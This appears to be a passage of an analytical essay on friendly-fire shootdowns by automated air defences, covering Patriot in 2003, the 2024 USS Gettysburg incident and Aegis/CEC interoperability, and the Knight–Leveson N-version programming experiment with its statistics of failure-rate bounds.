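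The Army's behaviour supports him, because in 1991 its units moved away from automatic engagement after firing at false targets. The exercises of 2000 and 2002 are consistent with the incidents Hawley reports from operational tests, although the brief statements about the exercises omit which mode the batteries were using.

These records contain no comparable warning about the rule that classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley and his colleagues had called the engagement algorithms brittle before 1984, but they were judging how automatic mode handled ordinary aircraft. Exercises showed Patriots targeting friendly aircraft, but not that the limits for anti-radiation missiles were to blame. The British board's criticism came in May 2004, fourteen months after the shootdown. Yet those limits were the easiest part of the problem to find by inspection, since a person with access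 could have read them and compared them with the flight profile of a landing aircraft. The warnings that did exist came from exercises, field experience and psychology.

### Logic from the edge of space

By Hawley's account, Safeguard, the source of Patriot's automatic engagement logic, left most of the battle to the computer once its operators had given the signal to begin. The difference between its task and Patriot's is easiest to see as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real threat, *M* the cost of failing to shoot at a real one, and *F* the cost of shooting at something harmless. Shooting is the better choice when

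*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

For a nuclear warhead heading for an American missile field, *M* is very large. If missing a warhead is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a shot, the system should fire once *p* exceeds about 0.1 per cent. For a suspected anti-radiation missile, *M* is the loss of a radar and perhaps its crew, and *F* may be the loss of an aircraft and its crew. If the two are equally bad, the system should fire only when *p* exceeds 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but the threshold should be higher in the second case.

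Moving the logic to Patriot also lowered *p*, because over Kuwait a track with missile-like numbers might come from a descending jet or another Patriot's radar. A threshold that made sense for Safeguard could therefore make Patriot fire far too readily, even if the code worked as intended.

Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard explains less about the loss of the Tornado than about the loss of the F/A-18. Safeguard had to stop intercontinental missiles, so it had little reason to include limits for missiles that home on radars. A human crew also made the launch at the Tornado. Patriot seems to have kept Safeguard's engagement sequence, which a computer carries through with few points at which people can intervene. Even this claim is based on one engineer's remark to Hawley, not on a comparison of the two programs.

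### Millions of chances

The Defense Science Board gave a statistical reason to expect fratricide. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of major combat, and roughly 60 Patriot units were in the region, so a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. With that many opportunities, even a very unlikely failure could happen more than once. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives a figure of 54 batteries, which makes little difference to the argument.

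The illustration below uses 60 units and 41,000 flights, which make 2,460,000 unit-flight pairs, and varies the share of pairs in which the unit tracked the aircraft. The shares are assumptions, and so is treating each pair as one independent chance of error.

| Share of flights each unit tracked | Observations | Error rate at which two shootdowns are expected | Error rate for a 95 per cent chance of none |
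|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,460,000 | 1 in 1,230,000 | 1 in 48 million |
| One in ten | 246,000 | 1 in 123,000 | 1 in 4.8 million |
| One in a hundred | 24,600 | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 480,000 |

Two shootdowns are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. In the first row, any true rate between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 340,000 is statistically compatible with two shootdowns. A commander who wanted a good chance of a month without a shootdown would have needed an error rate far lower than any series of exercises could confirm.

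The shortage of real targets made Patriot's errors look worse. It fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its targets were friendly. With 900 incoming missiles and the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 per cent, even if the code were identical. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

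The rule that misclassified the Tornado had the same weakness more severely, because it treated a missing transponder reply as a sign of a missile. If 500 friendly flights matched the rule's flight profile during the war and one transponder in fifty failed to reply, ten friendly flights would meet the whole rule. Even if the enemy also fired one real anti-radiation missile at the battery, ten of the eleven tracks that met the rule would be friendly. The true share of friendly tracks may have been higher, since such missiles usually come from aircraft and Central Command reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. The battery's crew could not be sure of that on the third night.

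However, the calculation can make the system look better than it was, because it treats errors as rare and independent, whereas false tracks were frequent and came in clusters. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, probably friendly aircraft, and the officers refused to fire because they no longer trusted the system. If "hundreds" of false tracks means 300, then one in 300 led to a shootdown, and people and procedures stopped the rest. Rarity explains why there were only two deadly errors, but not why commanders were surprised by a fault that had appeared on their displays for weeks.

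### What the later tests found

By December 2004 the Army was reporting software improvements to identification, classification and track matching, but the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) kept finding problems. In its report for 2010, DOT&E recorded that Patriot performed better against some threats and worse against others from one software version to the next, a reminder that changing written rules can shift errors as well as remove them. It also said that Patriot's complexity had outgrown its operators' abilities and training. Seven years after the accident in which a missing IFF reply had been decisive, testers were still waiting for an upgrade that would let their simulators model IFF.

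DOT&E's report for 2013, on the next version, again found that performance had improved against some threats and worsened against others. DOT&E also repeated two requests directly relevant to the 2003 shootdowns. It wanted Patriot tested in large joint exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors, and it wanted the models and simulations checked with a flight test against a target that behaved like an anti-radiation missile.

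The Patriot software version tested in 2016 was supposed to reduce false tracks and improve identification. DOT&E found that in ground tests with mostly simulated targets, Patriot did not always detect, classify and discriminate targets properly. The new IFF software sent too many queries and did worse than the previous version, so the Army changed it again. The training software sometimes produced spurious alerts. The Army put off the flight test against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target. In its entry for 2018, DOT&E still listed reducing false tracks among the improvements the software was meant to deliver. DOT&E had classified its report on the operational test.

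These findings do not include an error rate, and the public reports leave out the details. They do show that after thirteen years of work on rules the Army owned and could read, the rules' classifications were still not reliably correct, even in tests. Hawley, writing at about the same time, says incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

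### Later shootdowns blamed on Patriot

The first explanations for the Tornado shootdown were wrong. Riggs's battalion heard that the dead crew were at fault, and the press reported that they had failed to switch on their IFF or had strayed from the cleared zone on their way back. The board of inquiry found that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, by accident or on purpose, and that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures.

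People can also be quick to blame the weapon. On 26 August 2024, Ukraine lost an F-16 during a large Russian missile and drone attack, and its pilot, Oleksiy Mes, was killed. Within days, Mariana Bezuhla, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said that a Patriot had shot it down. Even if she was right, that would not by itself show that the software was at fault. A crew in semi-automatic mode can misidentify a correctly tracked aircraft, and a headquarters can fail to tell the crew that a friendly aircraft is coming. To blame the automation, an investigator would need to know the battery's mode, how the software classified the aircraft and what orders the crew had received.

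When American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early suspicion again fell on Patriot, but later reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter. If those reports are correct, no Patriot rule was involved, and the fighter misidentified the American aircraft. Because Patriot had only two confirmed shootdowns in 2003, wrongly adding this case to its record would have raised the total by half.

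## Aegis ships sharing tracks: the 1998 trials and the 2024 shootdown

Patriot's false tracks in 2003 may have come from accidental interference between neighbouring radars. US Navy ships link their radars deliberately, so that one ship can fire at a target that another has detected. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters returning to their aircraft carrier and destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected and survived. For weeks the cruiser had been having trouble with the systems that share tracks and identify friendly aircraft. The navy had a related problem in 1998, when Aegis and a new data-sharing system did not work properly together aboard two other cruisers.

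### Sharing conclusions and sharing measurements

Aegis ships get data from each other in two ways. One is a tactical data link. Vincennes used Link 11, but the main data link is now Link 16, which also connects the fighters. A ship on a data link forms its own track of an object, decides what the object is and sends out that conclusion. Ships and aircraft on Link 16 also broadcast their own position and identity in PPLI (precise participant location and identification) messages. A fighter that sends these messages appears as friendly across the network even if its IFF transponder has failed.

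The other way is the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which shares measurements before any ship has interpreted them. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* describes a distribution system that sends each unit's radar and IFF measurements to the other CEC units in line of sight, and a processor aboard each unit that combines them with its own measurements to build tracks. Aegis displays those tracks and can use them to engage a target.

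Sharing tracks gives a ship more time. A cruiser's radar antenna 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from only about 25 kilometres away, because the horizon hides it until then. At 250 metres per second, the missile arrives 100 seconds later. If a destroyer 20 kilometres nearer the attacker passes on its measurements, the cruiser has 180 seconds.

### Why two correct programs can disagree

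Any program that combines reports from several radars needs a rule for deciding whether two reports come from the same aircraft. One program might treat reports less than 1,000 metres apart as one aircraft, while another uses a limit of 500 metres. If one ship's bearings are off by 0.4 degrees, it will misplace an aircraft 100 kilometres away by about 700 metres. These figures are invented, but radars do have alignment errors.

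| What is in the air | Distance between the reports (m) | Tracks with the 1,000 m limit | Tracks with the 500 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft, radars well aligned | 200 | one | one |
| One aircraft, one radar 0.4 degrees out | 700 | one | two |
| Two aircraft close together, radars well aligned | 700 | one | two |
| Two aircraft further apart, radars well aligned | 1,500 | two | two |

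The 500-metre program is wrong in the second row, and the 1,000-metre program is wrong in the third. Both limits are reasonable, and each program could pass every test its makers set. A ship that ran only one of them would have one consistent picture, but a ship that runs one inside Aegis and the other inside CEC has two, and it needs another rule to decide what the crew sees.

The disagreement can then affect identification. If one friendly jet has two tracks and sends one IFF reply, the software may attach the reply to only one of them. The crew then sees a friendly aircraft and a second, unidentified one that does not exist. Looser matching makes this rarer, but it also makes it easier for a friend's reply to attach to an enemy flying nearby. Aboard Vincennes, an operator mistook another aircraft's reply for the airliner's. Stricter matching reduces the risk of attaching a reply to the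 wrong aircraft, but makes the software more likely to miss the link between a friendly aircraft's correct reply and its track.

Two programs can also use the same value to mean different things. One might record "no reply" only after it has sent a query and received no answer, while the other also uses "no reply" for an aircraft it has not yet queried. Someone who read either program alone would find no mistake.

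This makes the code harder to inspect in practice, because the fault is in neither program. DOT&E lists Lockheed Martin first among the main contractors for Aegis and Raytheon as the main contractor for CEC. To find a mismatch by reading, an analyst would need both programs, a full description of the messages between them, and a reason to suspect the rule that turned out to matter. Each new software version also adds pairings to check. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry for 2025, the navy plans six versions of one current Aegis release. If all six were at sea, two ships could have any of 21 combinations of versions, not counting the carriers and radar aircraft that join CEC through different software.

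### USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg, 1998

Richard Price, a naval analyst at GAO, said in Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (August 1998) that software interoperability problems aboard the cruisers USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg had recently forced the navy to delay its decision on full-rate production of CEC, the point at which it would begin buying the system in quantity. Wikipedia's *USS Vicksburg (CG-69)* identifies the Aegis software as Baseline 6, one of the navy's numbered releases.

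Price thought the cause lay partly in how the navy was modernising its ships. "There's no such thing as plug and play," he said, and he described installing commercial equipment aboard ships as trial and error. The navy had access to the people who wrote both programs. If any of them had predicted from the code that the two would clash, the navy would have had little reason to put the combination on two cruisers. It learned of the problem by running the programs together.

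The delay is good evidence that the problem was serious, since a programme office does not willingly postpone production. Price worked for an auditor with no stake in the system, and he was describing a recent event. But he does not describe the symptoms in his remarks, and they matter for judging what anyone could have foreseen. Duplicate tracks might lead a crew to waste missiles, while a swapped identity could lead it to fire on a friendly aircraft. An officer who knew only that Aegis and CEC did not work well together would have had reason to distrust the shared picture, but could not have said which aircraft were in danger.

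This case still comes closer to practical foresight than most of the Patriot warnings. The finding concerned a particular combination of software on two named ships, and the navy acted on it before it had bought CEC in quantity. But the fault already existed when it was found. The finding is also little evidence about Gettysburg's software in 2024, because the navy had moved on to Baseline 9 by then. The lesson about method did carry over, which is that only joint operation shows whether separately written programs agree.

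The navy can do some of this on land. It links real combat systems at several shore sites through simulated data links and CEC, runs the same scripted air battle on all of them in sync, and records how each responds. Such a test can show two systems responding differently to the same radar data. By design, operators do very little in it, so it shows much less about how a tired crew would deal with the difference.

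### Testing CEC after 1998

By May 2002, CEC had been to sea on several Aegis cruisers, according to MarineLink (2002), which describes the first trials with Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. During one week in April, USS Shoup exchanged radar data with the cruiser USS Cape St. George, and USS McCampbell connected with a radar aircraft while still in the builders' yard. These trials checked that data could pass between the units, but two ships can exchange every measurement perfectly and still build different tracks.

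The navy declared CEC fully operational in 2005, but DOT&E continued to find gaps. In its recommendations for 2016, DOT&E told the navy to find out why some CEC messages were not consistently reaching all the units in a network. Even if each update of a track's identity reached each of four other ships 99 per cent of the time, and was never resent, about 4 updates in 100 would leave at least one ship with a different picture from the rest.

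A carrier group's radar aircraft have their own version of CEC. The navy did not follow the approved plan when it tested this version in 2019, so DOT&E could not judge its effectiveness. The results did suggest that the equipment was "not reliable" and that the navy might have corrected some earlier faults. In 2020 DOT&E asked for more testing aboard the aircraft, but the navy took no action on the request in the year to September 2024.

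Joint tests are harder to carry out than single-ship tests because every participating unit must work on the same day. In a December 2023 trial on a Zumwalt-class destroyer, another CEC unit that was meant to take part had an equipment failure, so the testers could not evaluate how the system distributes data, which was a main purpose of the trial.

The navy ran no operational tests of the version of CEC used on Aegis ships in the year to September 2024, the last full test year before Gettysburg fired on the fighters. DOT&E had too little data to say whether the system was effective.

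Testers were aboard Gettysburg in August and September 2023, about fifteen months before the shootdown. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry for 2023, her crew tracked piloted aircraft and simulated engaging them, and also practised against small fast boats. Across the ships it tested, DOT&E had lasting concerns about the reliability of the hardware and the stability of the software in the Aegis display system and the main radar. Its entry does not mention IFF. Tests of the cruiser's software version were still unfinished the following year, when DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entry repeated the same concerns. These concerns were about the system's general condition, and a captain could not have worked out from them that his own fighters would appear as unknown aircraft.

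### The night of the shootdown

Gettysburg was the air-defence ship for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose strike group had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. A 152-page navy command investigation of the shootdown was released in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The times below come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which gives the time of the launches in GMT. The earlier times appear to be GMT too.

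| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches an attack on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike aircraft to air defence |
| Before 23:25 | Aircraft return to the carrier, and Gettysburg's crew believes that all of them have landed |
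| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two F/A-18s |
| Until about 23:30 | The strike group's watch officer gives no order to stop |

As the fighters came back, the cruiser had to reduce the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The watch in the combat information center was also changing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and that the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

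The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, which was reasonable given what the crew believed. If every friendly aircraft had landed, an unknown object flying towards the carrier soon after a missile attack was probably another missile. The crew's beliefs were wrong, and no rule in the ship's software could have corrected the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed.

The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb, thought it was going after a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile's motor burned out before it reached the aircraft. The pilot estimated that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives a consistent distance of 100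 feet, as an F/A-18F is about 60 feet long. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly fighter but did not fire at it.

One detail suggests that the strike group's tactical picture did not match the cruiser's. At 23:25 the strike group's staff lawyer noticed friendly tracks, in blue, on what others had identified as a missile, and soon afterwards someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." If the lawyer's display used different data from the cruiser's, it already showed the correct identity while the cruiser was firing. But the label could also have changed at that moment, and the public accounts do not specify which happened.

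### Failed equipment and faulty software

The investigators recorded repeated losses of Link 16 aboard Gettysburg in the days and hours before the shootdown. They also listed a problem with PPLI, the messages in which a fighter identifies itself, among the ship's deficiencies. A ship loses these messages if the link drops or if it has a fault in handling them.

Several sailors who stood watch on the cruiser told investigators about frequent IFF faults. Old IFF replies stayed on the display. Replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that has replaced Mode 4, did not appear. Some replies did not match up with CEC's tracks, and some IFF tracks spiraled. Investigators called these failures intermittent, which makes them harder to catch because a check will pass if it is done while the system is working.

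A stale IFF reply can cause a missed match. A jet flying at 150 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in 30 seconds. If the reply on the display is 30 seconds old and the software searches only within 2 kilometres of each track, it will not match the reply to the jet, even though the jet answered correctly. The matching rule can therefore work as written and still leave a friendly aircraft unidentified. These figures are illustrative, and the navy has not published the cause of the mismatch.

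Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post about the shootdown, claims that CEC was out of action that night and that it would have identified the fighter exactly, independently of any other system. Press accounts of the investigation do not confirm that CEC was down. The second claim is also too strong, because CEC gets identity partly from IFF measurements. If IFF was not matching its tracks, CEC could have tracked the jet's position perfectly without identifying whose it was.

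Such links between systems make backups less independent than they look. Gettysburg had roughly four ways to recognise a returning fighter: its IFF reply, its PPLI messages over Link 16, the combined CEC picture, and the crew's own knowledge of who was still in the air. If each failed independently for one returning aircraft in ten, all four would fail together for one in 10,000. If the fault in IFF also removed identity from CEC, the figure would be one in 1,000. If losing Link 16 also left the crew not knowing who was still flying, it would be one in 100.

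U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary, attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article reports the IFF malfunction. That statement is hard to accept, because the investigation, as quoted by The War Zone, counts the deficient IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances that made the decision to fire wrong.

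### Seven days in forty-five

Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined the carrier only three or four days earlier. The two ships spent nearly 60 per cent of their time under way apart over the whole deployment, and an even larger share just before the fighting. The cruiser's crew did not help plan the strikes of 21 December, and watchstanders did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

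The group had also trained together less than it intended. A shortage of tankers on the US East Coast cut a ten-day joint exercise at sea to two days. A strike group official told investigators there had been no time to find out that something did not work and try it another way.

When ships and aircraft spend fewer days operating together, they also have fewer chances to discover faults in how they share tracks. Suppose that such a fault appears on one joint day in ten. The chance that nobody sees it is 81 per cent over two days, 48 per cent over the seven that Gettysburg had, 35 per cent over ten and less than 1 per cent over 45. The real benefit of more days could be smaller, because people may see a fault once without understanding it. Still, sailors could encounter faults of this kind only by operating together, as the navy had learned aboard Hue City and Vicksburg.

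Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that the reduced training "adversely impacted interoperability" between the cruiser and the carrier's air wing. The term seems to cover both machines and people, such as the controllers who guide returning pilots and the sailors who must know which route those pilots will take.

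### Who knew before the night

Knowledge of the faults was spread across several groups of people, and the ones who had to decide had the least of it.

| Problem | Who knew beforehand |
|---|---|
| Weak interoperability on Gettysburg | The navy, early in the deployment |
| Losses of Link 16 | The cruiser's crew, in the preceding weeks and hours |
| Recurring IFF faults | Several of the cruiser's watchstanders |
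| IFF not working that night | Not the operators who had just come on watch |
| The IFF fault affecting the whole fleet | Apparently no one until after the shootdown |

The earliest of these warnings came soon after the deployment began in September, when the navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation. The problems affected how the system managed the network, reported tracks, identified objects, tracked them jointly with other units, and coordinated weapons. These functions provide most of what a crew needs to know which aircraft not to fire on.

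The IFF faults were more specific. A sailor who knew that replies sometimes failed to attach to tracks could have predicted, without access to the source code, that a friendly jet would sooner or later appear as unknown. The ship could easily have acted on this prediction by telling each new watch about the fault, asking the carrier by voice whether any aircraft were still out, and requiring a second confirmation before firing at anything near the landing route.

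The public record does not show that anyone stated this forecast. The watchstanders spoke to investigators after the shootdown, when any earlier fault would have seemed significant. The War Zone reports that the crew did not properly report the system failures up the chain of command, while Air Force Times writes that the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Both can be true if the staff heard about some faults without learning how often they recurred. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed the investigation: "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated." By his account, an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw.

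In February 2024, ten months before the shootdown, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone, according to Business Insider. Its missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The error may have had nothing to do with Aegis, but it showed that ships defending against drones and missiles there could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

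Knowing about a fault does not tell anyone when it will cause a shootdown. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the navy later found that the IFF fault was not confined to one ship. If, for illustration, 30 ships had each carried the fault for 60 days, that would be one aircraft destroyed in 1,800 ship-days. An officer who predicted every day that the fault would cause a friendly shootdown the next day would almost always have been wrong. As with IFF failures in exercises before 2003, the useful forecast was that friendly aircraft would sometimes go unidentified, and commanders could plan for that without knowing the date.

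### The captain's decision

The investigators blamed the cruiser's captain most. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given everything available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They found that he had little awareness of what was happening around the ship and that his team could not help him regain it. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited him.

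The investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not speak up as their training required. They also thought that the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet, though there was very little time to do so because the two launches were about a minute apart. The failure to give any order for almost five minutes is harder to excuse, since a third fighter had also been a target.

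This differs from the Vincennes finding, where Fogarty concluded that the consoles had held the right data and the crew had misreported it. Gettysburg's displays showed friendly jets as unknown, and the case against the captain rests on other information, such as the schedule of returning aircraft and the ship's history of IFF faults. Investigators reasoned that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and his crew's lack of proficiency. In effect, they held him responsible for not predicting problems that he could have foreseen from experience aboard his own ship.

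That reasoning is fair if the reports of the faults reached him, or if he should have made sure that they did. It is weaker for the software fault, which the rest of the navy had not yet recognised. He had also foreseen one of the risks. He was surprised when commanders reassigned the strike aircraft to air defence that evening, and he called his superiors to object, but the cruiser's crew still did not keep track of which fighters were in the air. He gave up command early in 2025. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure alone is poor evidence of a punishment, and the navy has declined to publish its disciplinary decisions.

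### Repairs and further trials

When the navy released the investigation, a senior surface officer told reporters that the interoperability fault affecting IFF was "across the board" rather than confined to cruisers. He said the fighting had exposed a number of faults in the Aegis code that put crews at some risk. Another officer said the navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in Aegis, not only the IFF fault, and praised the contractors for how quickly they could now correct software. The navy also started 15 training initiatives.

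As with Patriot's clock in 1991, engineers made the repairs quickly once people in the field had reported the symptoms. They had been able to read the Aegis code throughout the months when sailors were seeing stale replies on their screens.

In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, the navy held an operational test on another cruiser, USS Chosin. The ship ran the software version tested aboard Gettysburg in 2023 and tracked targets with the destroyer USS Mustin over a CEC network. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin cut the test short. DOT&E writes that the exercises "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC", but does not describe them. The result does not show whether the IFF repair worked, because DOT&E does not say whether Chosin had received it.

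In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, DOT&E still had too little data to judge how effective the Baseline 9 versions of Aegis were. It found that one of the newer versions was not currently suitable for operations because of low reliability and availability. The navy expects to finish testing the series in the year to September 2027, and DOT&E will then write a classified report.

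## Twenty-seven hand-written launch programs, tested a million times

DOT&E wrote year after year that it had too little data to judge the software on Aegis ships. Nobody can run a cruiser through a million engagements, but a small launch program can be tested that many times. In 1984, the computer scientists John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had 27 people independently write one from the same specification, then ran every version on the same million cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the results.

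The experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's output. This improves reliability most when the versions fail independently, so that two seldom fail on the same input.

### The launch rule

The task came from an aerospace company and describes a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether two consecutive points lie more than a given distance apart, whether three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius, and whether three points bend away from a straight line by more than a given angle. Other inputs determine which conditions matter and whether to join them by "and" or "or". If every relevant combination is true, the program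 unlocks the launch.

For each test case, a program produces 241 true-or-false results, and only the last is the launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if the program crashed or any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases. Their failure rates are higher than the rates of wrong launch decisions because an error in one condition often leaves the decision unchanged.

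These programmers had an easier job than those who wrote Patriot's software. The specification required them to assume complete inputs within the stated ranges, so they did not have to handle merged tracks or missing IFF replies. Nothing carried over from one run to the next, so a fault that grew with running time, like Patriot's clock error, could not occur.

Nine of the programmers studied at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. They worked alone, in Pascal, with fifteen solved examples. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program.

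### What a million cases turned up

| Failures in a million cases | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 53 to 97 | 6 |
| 115 to 936 | 9 |
| 1,149 to 2,297 | 3 |
| 9,656 | 1 |

The programs failed about 700 times per million tests on average, and the worst one accounted for half of all the failures. A program that fails as often as the worst one still has about a one in seven chance of passing 200 random tests.

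Even the worst program was right in 99.03 per cent of cases, yet fifteen of the 21 students who estimated their program's reliability gave a figure below 99 per cent. If they took the question to mean the share of correct cases, at least fifteen people misjudged code that they had written, tested and could read in full. Underestimating a weapon's reliability is safer than overestimating it, but their estimates were still poor forecasts.

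The failures also overlapped. Given the rates in the table, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including 704 in which three or more failed and two in which eight did. Voting still helped: *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) put the average failure rate of a three-program vote at 40 per million, against 700 for a single program. With independent failures, the vote's rate would have been about one per million.

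### Comparing cosines instead of angles

Four of the 27 programmers used a shortcut that looks correct when you read it. To find which of two angles was smaller, they compared the cosines, which are quicker to calculate from three points than the angles themselves. The cosine falls steadily as an angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so the larger cosine always belongs to the smaller angle.

But the specification required the programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits, using a function that Knight and Leveson supplied. They had added this rule to stop harmless rounding differences from looking like failures. Six digits of a cosine do not carry the same information as six digits of an angle, as two invented cases show. The condition holds if the angle is smaller than the limit, both in radians.

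| | Near a straight line | Near a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 3.140793 | 1.570801 |
| Limit | 3.141293 | 1.570802 |
| Angles to six digits | 3.14079 and 3.14129 | 1.57080 and 1.57080 |
| Correct result | condition holds | condition fails |
| Cosines | −0.999999680 and −0.999999955 | −0.00000467 and −0.00000567 |
| Cosines to six digits | equal | different |
| Result of the shortcut | condition fails | condition holds |

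The cosine hardly changes near a straight line, so the shortcut misses a real difference there. Near a right angle the cosine is close to zero, so six significant digits capture much smaller changes, and the shortcut detects a difference that should be ignored under the specification.

The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program in the million cases. A program with a fault that rare passes a 200-case acceptance test at least 96 per cent of the time. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed that understanding and knowledge of the six-digit rule, which is in a different part of the specification from the angle conditions.

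This fault made programs fail together on only eight occasions, so it explains little of the overlap in failures. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent errors, and others had made seemingly unrelated errors that made programs fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Points in a straight line are a likely example. Besides the cosine shortcut, more than one programmer forgot that three points also lie in a straight line when the angle between them is zero. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did.

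*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the old specification to AI coding agents, which made mistakes in the same part of the problem. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases, and 27 of those then had no failures in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. If the limit is 6, a correct program reports that the points fit, and one that uses the first circle reports that they do not.

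### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped found N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Most of their objections also affect what we can conclude from it about weapons.

The programmers were students, and 21 of the 26 who answered a questionnaire had worked for less than a year outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson replied that the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had made several of the same faults as others. This is an anecdote, and they conceded that professionals would probably produce somewhat different results, but they doubted that there would be fewer shared failures. A NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, though students wrote those too. The coding agents replace the students, but they share training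 material, which may lead them to make the same errors.

The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, while Patriot's software had more than a million, so their failure rates are a poor guide to a real weapon's. The difference in size is no reason to expect real weapons to be more reliable, since many faults arise at the interfaces between large components, and a 500-line program has few of these.

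Critics said 200 random cases were too few to test critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that they would be, but explained that the 200 cases were only a screen after the programmers' own tests. They also argued that each case represented an unusual radar event, since most scans look like the one before. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million cases would cover about twenty years of service.

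They answered the complaint that the inputs were random by saying that staff at Boeing had judged the distribution realistic for this application. The results therefore depend on Boeing's judgement, and every numerical estimate of a weapon's reliability depends on a similar judgement about its inputs.

### Three divided by *n*

Six of the programs passed a million cases without a failure. To calculate the failure rates that this record rules out, let *p* be the true chance of failure per case.

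- The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- Find the *p* at which this chance is only 5 per cent: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
- For small *p*, the left side is very close to e^(−*np*), so *np* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996.
- Therefore *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a program's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, it would have less than one chance in twenty of running *n* cases without a failure, so 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound. For the six programs with no failures, the bound is 3 per million, and lowering it to one per million would take about three million clean cases each. Passing the 200-case acceptance test gives a bound of only 1.5 per cent, and the worst program's failure rate, just under 1 per cent, was within it. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the engineers then correct the program, it is a different program, and strictly the count starts again.

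The calculation uses only the number of cases and the absence of failures. A learned model with fixed parameters and a clean record of three million cases therefore has the same bound as a Patriot battery with that record, even though the model's decisions come from fitted parameters and the battery's from written thresholds.

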